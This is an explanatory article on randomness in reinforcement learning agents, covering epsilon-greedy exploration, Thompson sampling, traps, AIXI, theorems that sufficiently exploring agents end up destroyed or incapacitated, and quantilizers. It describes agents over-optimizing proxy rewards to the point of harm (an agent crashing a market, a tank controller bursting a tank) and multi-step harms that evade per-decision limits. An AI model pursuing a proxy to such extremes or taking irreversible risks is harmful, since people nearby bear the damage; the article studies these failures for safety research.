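# Random action in AI agents as a safety measure and as a cause of irreversible harm

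## Random action, exploration and harm that cannot be undone

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to the results. Many agents choose some of their actions at random, usually in order to learn, since an agent that only repeats what has worked so far cannot find out that something else works better. Some safety researchers think randomness can also make agents safer, because an agent that acts partly at random is less likely to pursue a badly specified goal to an extreme. But a random action can also do damage that no later learning can repair.

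### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic loop. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state, where the loop starts again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy may specify a single action for each state, or it may assign a probability to every action, in which case the action is chosen at random according to those probabilities.

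The agent aims for a high total reward over time, which can mean giving up reward now. Bista's example is a drone that works as a flying mobile-phone mast. It gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but if its battery is nearly empty, it gets more in total by leaving to recharge.

The standard way to describe such a problem is as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state and reward. It usually also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, so the agent maximizes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

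In most problems of interest, the agent does not know these probabilities at first and has to act to learn them. Exploration means taking an action to learn what it does, even though another action looks better given what the agent already knows. Exploitation means taking the action that looks better.

### Exploring by chance and exploring with a purpose

The simplest way to explore is epsilon-greedy choice, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Watkins (1989) and Sutton (1996). The agent takes a random action with probability ε, usually with equal chances for all actions, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If ε is 0.01, one decision in a hundred is random on average.

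*DORA The Explorer* (2018) points out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of every action in every state, is guaranteed to reach the right estimates only if it tries each action in each state infinitely often. Random action achieves that with no design effort, at least where the agent can't break anything. The paper also notes that an agent that acts purely at random keeps trying an action it already knows to be disastrous. Epsilon-greedy choice makes those repeats rarer but does not stop them.

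Epsilon-greedy choice is undirected exploration, which relies on chance alone, with no regard to what the agent might learn or break. Directed exploration aims at the actions whose results would teach the agent most. The distinction goes back to *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun, 1992). According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the effort of directed exploration can grow polynomially with the number of states, while that of undirected exploration in general grows exponentially. For example, in a corridor of 20 doors where each wrong turn leads back to the start, an agent that flips a coin at every door gets through about once in a million attempts. An agent that remembers which turns it has tried goes wrong at most once per door, so it needs at most 21 attempts.

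Directed exploration can still be random. Thompson sampling, for example, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given what the agent has seen. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares exploration methods on two actions with estimated values of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 around each estimate. Thompson sampling picks the worse-looking action about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation is halved, the rate drops to about 0.2%. Epsilon-greedy choice ignores the uncertainty and keeps picking the worse-looking action at the same rate.

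Directed exploration is not necessarily safer than random action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) observes that neither epsilon-greedy choice nor R-max, a directed method that treats every unfamiliar action as if it gave the highest possible reward, tries to avoid danger. The paper adds that an agent that follows one coherent exploratory plan for a long time may do more harm than one that acts at random, because a bad plan carried through can go further wrong than a stray action. It suggests using existing knowledge; for example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book about them instead of a tiger.

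### Traps, and the assumption that there are none

A trap is a state from which the agent can never regain what it has lost. A catastrophe here means harm that nobody can undo and that outweighs any gain from learning. Much of the theory of exploration excludes both by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) write informally in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually" in an ergodic environment.

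They complain that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter that has crashed cannot fly itself back to the launch pad. Human beginners seem to know without any theory that some mistakes cannot be undone. A novice with a model helicopter lifts it a few centimetres and sets it down again, and a sensible skier stays out of a valley with no lift out.

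*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) compares the assumption that the world is ergodic with another common simplification, that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes bell-curve noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real world, because its designers ruled out catastrophic failure by assumption.

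### Two arguments for randomness

The first argument is about entrenchment, a state in which a policy persists because following it never produces evidence against it. Leike and Hutter give an extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Their agent starts out nearly convinced that any departure from one particular policy will bring zero reward forever, so it never departs and never learns that it was wrong. An occasional random departure would reveal the error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to agents of this type.

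However, a little randomness is not always enough. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) build a small model in which an agent chooses between two branches and has to store three features of its surroundings in a two-dimensional memory, so some features must share space. While the agent stays on the first branch, where it earns 0, the best use of its memory is to lump together two features that never occur together there. They do occur together on the second branch, so when the agent tries that branch it makes errors, earns −0.5 and goes back. It would earn 0.5 on the second branch if its memory were rearranged to suit that branch.

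In that model, the best arrangement of the agent's memory does not begin to change until the agent takes the second branch more than about 38% of the time, so forcing it to do so in one decision out of a hundred has no effect. Shi and colleagues call this a trap, but "entrenchment" is a better word because nothing is permanently lost. The model was designed to show this effect, but in their experiments, neural networks that started with different preferences also ended up ranking the same two actions in opposite orders. They prove that keeping enough stored experience of the neglected action in the training data is one sufficient remedy. This requires no new random actions once the agent has that experience.

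The second argument for randomness is about over-optimization. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they give the agent a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. Over-optimization means raising the proxy so far that the true result gets worse. The abstract reprinted in *New paper* (2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market. The harder such an agent searches for the top score, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well but isn't what the designers want.

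Random choice helps here by making the extreme options unlikely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely fine but a hard search by a flawed standard might select the rotten one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Its average loss gets close to zero when the share of states with false rewards is small. But the agent first explores at random until it has visited every state, so this kind of guarantee assumes that the exploration does no lasting damage.

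These arguments support different kinds of randomness. To break entrenchment, an agent needs to occasionally pick at random from a set that includes actions it rates poorly. To limit over-optimization, it needs to randomize its ordinary decisions, favouring unremarkable actions over strange ones. Epsilon-greedy choice suits the first purpose but does very little for the second, because the agent still takes the action with the highest proxy score in all but a fraction ε of its decisions.

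### The argument against: small risks add up

In a paper of 1991, Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, already warned that random action might be a disadvantage when bad experiences carry a cost. When the cost is permanent, the problem gets worse with every repetition. If each decision carries an independent chance p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n decisions is

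1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and for any p above zero this approaches 1 as n grows.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an average reward can hide the risk of irreversible harm. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, where the robot has a 1% chance per trip of being destroyed. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route looks better. Yet a robot that always takes it completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for an average lifetime total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can keep earning.

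Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a second sense. A stream of rewards is ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's long lifetime. The robot's rewards are not ergodic in this sense, so an average over a thousand robots, each making its first trip, is a poor predictor of what happens to one robot that makes a thousand trips.

The same result holds when the risk varies from step to step. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, multiply together the chances of surviving each step and show that if the risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, an agent that nobody resets is certain to end up in a trap. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to move objects about on a table, and nobody put back what fell off. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose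 from 0.10 to 0.95. When the experimenters reset the scene after each episode, the share was zero throughout. They then fitted a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a trap, so the damage came from the lack of a way back rather than the difficulty of the task.

But the argument holds only if the risk stays above a fixed level. If the risk shrinks fast enough for the sum of all future risks to be finite, the agent has a real chance of surviving forever. The drawback is that it may learn less about its environment. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that sets ε to 1/t at step t may never learn about features that appear only rarely.

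### A tank with one fatal setting

In a hypothetical example, a controller for a storage tank chooses among 1,000 valve settings 10,000 times a year. One setting would burst the tank beyond repair, and nobody knows which. Experienced operators unknowingly avoid it out of habit and choose it only once in a million decisions, so they would burst the tank in about 1% of years.

Now suppose the controller uses epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.01 and gives all 1,000 settings an equal chance when it explores. If the best-looking setting is safe, the risk per decision is 0.01 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Over a year of 10,000 decisions, the risk is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is 63%.

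In return for the risk, the plant gets information about the settings the controller tries. The controller makes about 100 random draws a year, which gives any particular setting a 9.5% chance of being tried. In a year, it therefore tries about 9.5% of the settings and has a 9.5% chance of bursting the tank. The two figures are equal because a uniform draw is as likely to pick the fatal setting as any other. Trying half the settings this way would carry a 50% risk of bursting the tank.

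R-max would be worse. If one trial is enough to make a setting familiar, it tries the unfamiliar settings in turn and reaches the fatal one within 1,000 decisions, or about five weeks. Letting ε shrink as 1/t cuts the risk of ruin to about 1% in the first year and 1.4% over a century, although ruin is still certain in the limit. But the controller would make only about ten random draws in its first year and would learn almost nothing from them.

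A maximizer makes no random draws and always takes the setting with the highest proxy reward, such as litres pumped per hour. If the proxy ranks the fatal setting first, the tank bursts at the first decision. Adding epsilon-greedy choice would barely change the outcome. The controller would still take the top-ranked setting 99% of the time, and the tank would have about 1 chance in 10,000 of surviving two decisions.

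Whether random action is tolerable in a given agent turns on three questions:

- What does the agent draw from? A uniform draw hits the fatal setting once in 1,000 times, a draw from the operators' habits once in a million. A quantilizer draws from the best-scoring part of such habits, and a shield removes actions that a model of the world shows to be unsafe.
- How often does it draw? The controller might do so at every decision, at one in a hundred, or only while a cost limit (a cap on expected harm) leaves room for it. It might also hand the choice to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses in its place.
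- Who bears a bad draw? In a simulator nobody does. A firm with 1,000 such tanks under epsilon-greedy control would lose about 95 of them in the first year and could budget for that. The people who live next to one of the 95 would get no benefit from the average.

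## Theorems on agents that explore too little and agents that explore too much

Marcus Hutter, a reinforcement learning theorist, co-wrote two papers that describe opposite problems with exploration. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, written with Jan Leike, describes an agent that explores too little and keeps a poor policy forever. His later paper with Cohen and Catt describes an agent that explores enough to rule that out and ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

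### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

The 2015 paper is about AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined mathematically in 2000. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with higher probabilities for environments that shorter programs can simulate. After each step it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that better predicted the latest observation become more probable. It then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward across all the environments. No computer can carry out this calculation, but theorists use AIXI as a model of a very capable agent.

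*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. But another agent may do better in a particular environment.

The guarantee therefore depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter show how bad a prior can be. The agent described earlier, which is nearly convinced that any departure from one policy brings zero reward forever, is AIXI with what they call a "dogmatic" prior. The policy can be any computable one, however foolish. The prior gives most of the probability to a world with this penalty and only a small share, roughly δ, to worlds without it. While the agent follows the policy, its observations are equally likely in both kinds of world, so nothing it sees can shift probability from one to the other. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects less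 than δ from any departure, so it keeps following the policy for as long as it expects the policy to yield more than δ.

For example, suppose pressing button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B would always give 1, but the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the first press of B cuts off all reward forever. The average reward it expects from B is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so it presses A. A gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so after a million presses the probability is still 0.9. The agent forgoes half the available reward forever, which is optimal given its beliefs. It would try B only if A's reward fell below 0.1. With A's reward at 0.5, any probability above 0.5 would keep it from trying B.

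The same construction can hold AIXI to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter call the programming languages that produce such priors unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural one have failed.

Entrenchment doesn't require a strange prior. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a proof of a result by Laurent Orseau. For any prior, there is a computable environment in which an agent like AIXI, from some point on, always falls short of the best achievable value by half the maximum reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", since the agent decides that its present policy is good enough and stops checking for better ones.

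Cohen and colleagues work through a mild case. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown step and continue from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to this never happening. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action early is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then no longer worthwhile, even though it would mean giving up only a single reward of 0.5, so the agent would never discover rewards that started at step 200.

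### Asymptotic optimality

One response is to require that the agent learn to act optimally in every computable environment, whatever its prior. Lattimore and Hutter made this precise in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The agent's gap at each step is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could achieve from the same position, minus the agent's own expected discounted reward.

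- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The weak version allows an agent to keep making mistakes forever if they become rare. Suppose one lever gives a reward with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. If an agent pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, its average gap shrinks to zero. But the gap reopens at each of those steps, so this behaviour satisfies only the weak version.

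AIXI satisfies neither version. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy satisfies the strong one, so an agent that aims for it must choose some actions at random. A little undirected exploration gets an agent close. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define an idealized agent that uses epsilon-greedy choice with a constant ε. They prove that its gap eventually stays within any chosen tolerance δ if ε is at most δ(1 − γ)/10 and the agent's hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards.

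Both versions of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once an agent has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward, no policy could do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal. In *AIXIjs* (2017), Aslanides therefore advises taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt".

### Why enough exploration ends in destruction or incapacitation

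An agent that falls into a trap can still count as asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality causes the agent to fall into one. They recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He didn't test the idea, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to test it.

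The proof assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Maximal rewards may still occur now and then, even infinitely often. For a strongly optimal agent that keeps returning to the edge of a cliff, the argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that after some number of jumps, perhaps none, the agent never jumps again.
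2. There is a computable world that matches the real one exactly so far, but in which the next jump brings maximal reward forever. The agent cannot rule this world out, because it never makes that jump.
3. In that world, the best policy at the edge of the cliff is to jump, and its value is 1. The agent doesn't jump, so it experiences exactly what it would in the real world, where its value stays below 1. Its gap there never closes.
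4. The agent is therefore not optimal in every computable world, which contradicts the assumption. So it must jump again. The same argument applies after every jump, so it jumps infinitely often.
5. If every jump has at least a probability p of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

The argument applies to any finite course of action that a program could describe, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must recur in a steady share of all steps.

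An agent can escape destruction only if, after some point, it never again has a recognizable chance of at least p to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a person or an autopilot with that limitation has lost most ordinary abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a psychiatric patient the means of self-destruction.

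The theorem applies to every event the agent could cause, including its own destruction and harm to someone else. Each event either happens or becomes one the agent can no longer cause.

Leike had reached a similar conclusion in his 2016 thesis, crediting the formulation to the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." He reasons that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure in it.

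### A false alarm and a true one

In the button example, the agent was wrong to expect disaster from B. Now consider a second world in which it is right, and the first press of B ends all reward. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart while it presses only A. If it never presses B, it averages a reward of 0.5 in either world. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 presses B about once in 200 steps, so it soon discovers the better button in the first world and soon loses all further reward in the second. Any exploration rate that lets the agent correct its mistake in the first world also exposes it to the disaster in the second.

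Leike and Hutter treat AIXI's refusal to explore under a dogmatic prior as a serious malfunction. Cohen and colleagues, Hutter among them, note that AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and say that in light of their theorem "this seems like reasonable behavior". Either judgement can be right, depending on where the 0.9 came from. Staying away from B is sensible if the 0.9 reflects real evidence about buttons like B, but it wastes half the reward if the 0.9 is an accident of the prior. The agent can't find out which is true by pressing A, and pressing B may leave it unable to do anything useful again.

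A simpler case shows that chance cannot solve this problem. One of two unmarked buttons gives a reward of 1 forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the first press is final. An agent that always presses the left button gets nothing in one of the two possible worlds. An agent that flips a coin gets half the maximum reward on average in both. Randomness therefore spreads the loss across the two worlds, but only information from outside the agent's own trials can reduce the total.

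### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a more selective way to explore. The agent draws one model of the world at random, according to the probability it currently assigns to each model, and acts for a while as if that model were true. Then it updates the probabilities and draws again.

In the two-button example, the agent draws the model in which B is safe about one time in ten, and then it presses B. Pressing A teaches it nothing about B, so after 44 draws the chance that it has pressed B is 99%. Pressing B corrects the dogmatic belief if that belief is false. But the agent considers this action 90% likely to be fatal. It takes the action anyway because, unlike AIXI, it acts on one model at a time and ignores what it would lose if another were true.

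Leike's thesis includes a proof that under Thompson sampling the expected gap shrinks to zero in any computable environment, along with an intuitive explanation. Some models predict too much reward, and the agent discovers the error when it follows them and gets less. Other models, like the dogmatic ones, predict too little, and the agent may never discover the error by following them. But the true model never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing models close to it and then gets more reward than the pessimistic models predicted. The agent has to follow each model it draws for a while because some rewards are several steps away. Cohen and colleagues class Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, a property that the thesis leaves open, but their warning applies either way. The model in which the next jump off the cliff leads to heaven fits everything seen so far,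 so the agent will sooner or later draw it.

How dangerous this is depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the tank controller draws a new model once a day and gives a 1% probability to models in which the fatal setting is the best one. If no observation changes that probability, the controller has about a 97% chance of bursting the tank within a year, compared with 9.5% for the epsilon-greedy controller. Its chance would fall to 9.5% if it gave those models a probability of about 1 in 3,650. Strong evidence that a setting is dangerous could lower the probability that far, but it would not affect the epsilon-greedy controller's random draws.

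Thompson sampling can also explore far more than the possible gain justifies. In an example from the thesis, one lever is known to give a reward slightly below 1, one of n other levers gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If the known lever gives 0.99 and there are 1,000 others, an agent that stays with the known lever for 1,000 pulls misses out on 10 points. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one and misses out on about 500 points. If one of the levers that give nothing were fatal, the agent would have an even chance of pulling it before finding the best lever.

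In other problems, agents that use this kind of randomness learn very efficiently. *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) compares it with optimistic methods, which add a bonus to every uncertain action. In the paper's first example, one road gives a certain reward of 1. The other has τ uncertain stretches with an expected total reward of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Independent errors partly cancel out, but common optimistic methods add a separate bonus for each stretch, so they overstate the uncertainty of the total by a factor of √τ.

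With 100 stretches and σ = 0.2, for instance, a bonus of one standard deviation per stretch makes the uncertain road look worth 2, so the optimistic agent takes it. The chance that this road is the better one is about 1 in 3.5 million, and Thompson sampling takes it with exactly that probability, however many stretches there are. Their second example, in which an action leads at random to one of N uncertain states, gives the same kind of error with a factor of √N. They also cite simulations of RiverSwim, a standard test problem, where a form of Thompson sampling learned much faster than an optimistic algorithm. An optimistic method could in principle combine the uncertainties correctly, but they suspect the computation would be intractable.

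All of these problems restart after a fixed number of steps, so a bad choice can ruin at most one episode. That assumption is reasonable in a simulator and roughly true for a health app that uses Thompson sampling to time its reminders, but it doesn't hold for the tank.

### Real agents have limited time and computing power

Nobody can build the agents in these theorems, because AIXI is not computable and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no asymptotically optimal agent is computable either. Real agents also run for a limited time, whereas asymptotic optimality only constrains behavior in the limit. An agent could do nothing for a thousand years before it starts to explore and still be asymptotically optimal. The destruction theorem therefore does not show when harm would occur or how likely it is within, say, ten years.

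In the tank example, Kim and Lee's condition with a tolerance of 0.1 limits ε to at most 0.001 for a short-sighted controller with γ = 0.9. At that rate, random draws hit the fatal setting once in a million decisions, which is a 1% risk per year, the same as the human operators', and a 63% risk over a century. A controller that looks about a year ahead (γ = 0.9999) may act at random at most once in a million decisions, or about once a century. Random draws then almost never burst the tank, but the controller learns almost nothing from them. The guarantee holds in both cases because it sets no time limit.

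Some evidence suggests that agents with limited computing power have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues tested approximate versions of Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents on a grid of 100 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents planned only six steps ahead, yet they explored until they fell into traps. An agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor, did better than all three. Because the grid had so many traps, however, we can infer little from this test about how often agents would come to harm where traps are rare.

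The most demanding assumption, I would argue, is hidden in the words "every computable environment".

The proof assumes an agent that cannot rule out the world in which the next jump off the cliff brings heaven. An engineer can build an agent that gives that world zero probability. Such an agent is no longer asymptotically optimal in the full sense, but it has no reason to jump. However, the engineer has to know in advance which possibilities are safe to ignore. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents keep a child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child can break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns to leave alone.

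Where mistakes are reversible, the same exploration is harmless. Leike's thesis shows this for environments in which the reward lost in recovering from even the worst start shrinks over time. Under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent whose expected gap shrinks to zero, such as one using Thompson sampling, also has an average shortfall per step that shrinks to zero, compared with following the best policy from the beginning.

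The 2020 theorem still holds, but later work on irreversible mistakes changes the goal. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that very little theory exists for agents that get a single attempt in a world where some actions are irreversible. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that under asymptotic optimality, an agent in a trap counts as a success. They instead measure, from the start, how far the agent falls short of a mentor it can ask for help. If what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and some standard conditions hold, both the average shortfall and the share of steps on which it asks can shrink to zero. But this result compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best possible policy. If the mentor always presses A, an agent that always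 presses A meets the standard perfectly without ever learning what reward B gives.

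## The quantilizer, which picks at random among good ordinary actions

A quantilizer draws at random from the actions that a trusted source might take, but only from the fraction that scores best on a proxy reward. This is a compromise between copying the source and maximizing the reward. An agent that copies the source in everything is as safe as the source but no more capable. Maximizing the reward may achieve much more, but the agent may also find an action that scores well and causes disaster.

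Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the idea in the paper *Quantilizers* (2016). It is a precise version of an older idea, satisficing, which means settling for any action that scores well enough. Nothing stops a satisficing agent from choosing the most extreme action, since that also scores well enough. A quantilizer can also choose an extreme action, but its design limits how often.

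### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a base distribution D, a score U, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. D(a) is the probability that a trusted source, such as human operators, would take action a. U(a) is the proxy reward the agent expects from that action. The agent then follows three steps.

1. It ranks all the actions by U, from best to worst.
2. It goes down the ranking and adds up the actions' probabilities under D until the total reaches q.
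3. It draws one of the actions it has counted, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

Each counted action gets probability D(a)/q, except the last, which may get less so that the probabilities sum to 1. All other actions get probability zero. If q is 1, the agent imitates the source. As q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-scoring action the source would ever take.

Suppose the tank's valve settings fall into five groups that score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 on the proxy reward, and the operators choose from these groups 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the time. Their average score is 67.6. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of the operators' choices. The top two groups make up 5% of those choices, and the other 5% comes from the group that scores 80. The quantilizer therefore scores 100 10% of the time, 90 40% of the time and 80 50% of the time, for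 an average of 86.

If there are too many actions to list, the agent can approximate this by drawing a large number of samples from D, scoring them and picking at random from the top fraction, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests. (The better-known best-of-N sampling takes the single best of N samples.)

A quantilizer uses randomness to limit over-optimization. It does little for the other use described earlier, countering entrenchment, because it never takes an action outside the top fraction. If it wrongly ranks a good action low, it will not discover the mistake by trying that action.

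### The bound on harm

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and that the proxy reward leaves out. The designers don't know c, but they assume that it is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is k. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, the quantilizer's average harm is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = k/q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. With q = 0.1 the average harm is at most 10 times that of the operators, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The bound holds for every possible c, so the designers need not guess what could go wrong.

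Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best policy with this guarantee. Suppose a policy takes one action more than 1/q times as often as D does. If that action caused all the harm, the policy's average harm would be more than 1/q times the operators'. For the guarantee to hold for every possible c, each action's probability must therefore be at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest proxy score under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

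"Best" here means the highest expected proxy reward for a given limit on harm, when the designers know only the average harm under D. A designer who knows which actions are dangerous can do better by removing them.

The result also explains why the agent has to choose at random. An agent that always takes the same action breaks the cap unless the operators take that action at least a fraction q of the time. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that this problem affects methods that add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy reward and then pick the best action. If there is a continuous range of actions, each with probability zero under D, the possible loss has no limit. A KL penalty, common in training language models, limits an agent's average divergence from D but does not cap individual actions.

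A smaller q raises both the proxy score and the possible harm. In the five-group example, suppose the operators' choices cause hidden wear worth 1 point on average. The true score that the designers can count on is the proxy score minus 1/q:

| q | Average proxy score | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 67.6 | 1 | 66.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.2 | 2 | 73.2 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 5 | 78 |
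| 0.1 | 86 | 10 | 76 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 20 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The guarantee is highest at q = 0.2. Lowering q further raises the proxy score by less than it raises the risk of wear. In practice the designers would have to estimate k, and they might get it badly wrong if the operators' worst mistakes are too rare to show up in the records.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result called "Goldilocks' law". A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward brings about catastrophe unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But however little information they put in, there is some proxy with which an agent kept close enough to a base distribution improves on present performance. The theorem doesn't show that the designers will pick such a proxy.

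### The tank with a quantilizer in control

The operators choose the fatal setting once in a million decisions, so the risk of a burst over a year of 10,000 decisions is about 1%. Suppose the proxy reward ranks that setting in the top fraction q, perhaps because the tank pumps fastest just before it bursts. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100,000 decisions, and the yearly risk is at most 9.5%. With q = 0.01, those limits rise to once in 10,000 decisions and about 63% a year.

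The epsilon-greedy controller's risk was also 9.5% a year, but only on the assumption that its proxy was harmless. The quantilizer's 9.5% is a worst case over all possible rankings.

If the proxy ranks the fatal setting below the top tenth, the quantilizer never chooses it and is safer than the operators. If the proxy's ranking is unrelated to the danger, the setting has about a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth. The overall risk for the year is then 10% of 9.5%, or about 1%, the same as the operators'. So a quantilizer adds danger only to the extent that the proxy favours harmful actions. Designers have reason to fear this, because a proxy that leaves out safety tends to reward cutting into safety margins.

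The risk also depends on how many decisions the quantilizer makes. If it makes 1,000 of the year's 10,000 decisions about the valve, at q = 0.1, and the operators make the rest, the total risk is at most about 1.9%. Taylor's subtitle describes quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers "for limited optimization", and limiting the number of decisions is one way to limit optimization.

### Harm that takes several moves

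The bursting tank is a favourable case because a single choice causes the harm. Suppose the harm takes three particular moves in a row. If the operators make each move with probability 0.01, they make all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three moves score highly on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may make each with probability 0.1, and all three with probability one in a thousand. The harm is then 1,000 times as likely, although no single move is more than 10 times as likely. For a harm that takes n moves, the factor can be as high as (1/q)ⁿ.

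The agent can avoid this by ranking whole plans and drawing once from the top tenth of them. The harmful sequence then becomes at most 10 times as likely, no matter how long it is, but the agent gains much less. In one of Taylor's examples, a player names two numbers between 0 and 1 and receives their sum, and the base distribution is uniform. If a quantilizer with q = 1/8 picks each number separately, both come from the range 0.875 to 1 and the average sum is 1.875. Some pairs of numbers become 64 times as likely as before. If it picks the two numbers together, it draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. No pair becomes more than 8 times as likely, but the average sum is only about 1.67.

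The difference grows with the number of decisions, because good and bad luck average out over a long plan. If the operators in the five-group example make 10,000 independent choices a year, their average score hardly varies from year to year. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of year-long plans would average about 67.8, barely above the operators' 67.6, while one that makes a new draw at every decision would average 86.

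Drawing separately at each decision is acceptable if the harms from different decisions add up, because the total harm then stays within 1/q times the operators' total. Taylor gives an example in which they do not add up. A program buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution of 50% for each. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million trades, runs the record as software. If the trades spelled out a dangerous program, the result could be disastrous. Yet no single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so checking each trade separately would not reveal the danger.

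Taylor does not expect a quantilizer that ranks trades one at a time to produce such a sequence, but the example shows that a limit on each decision cannot rule it out.

### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

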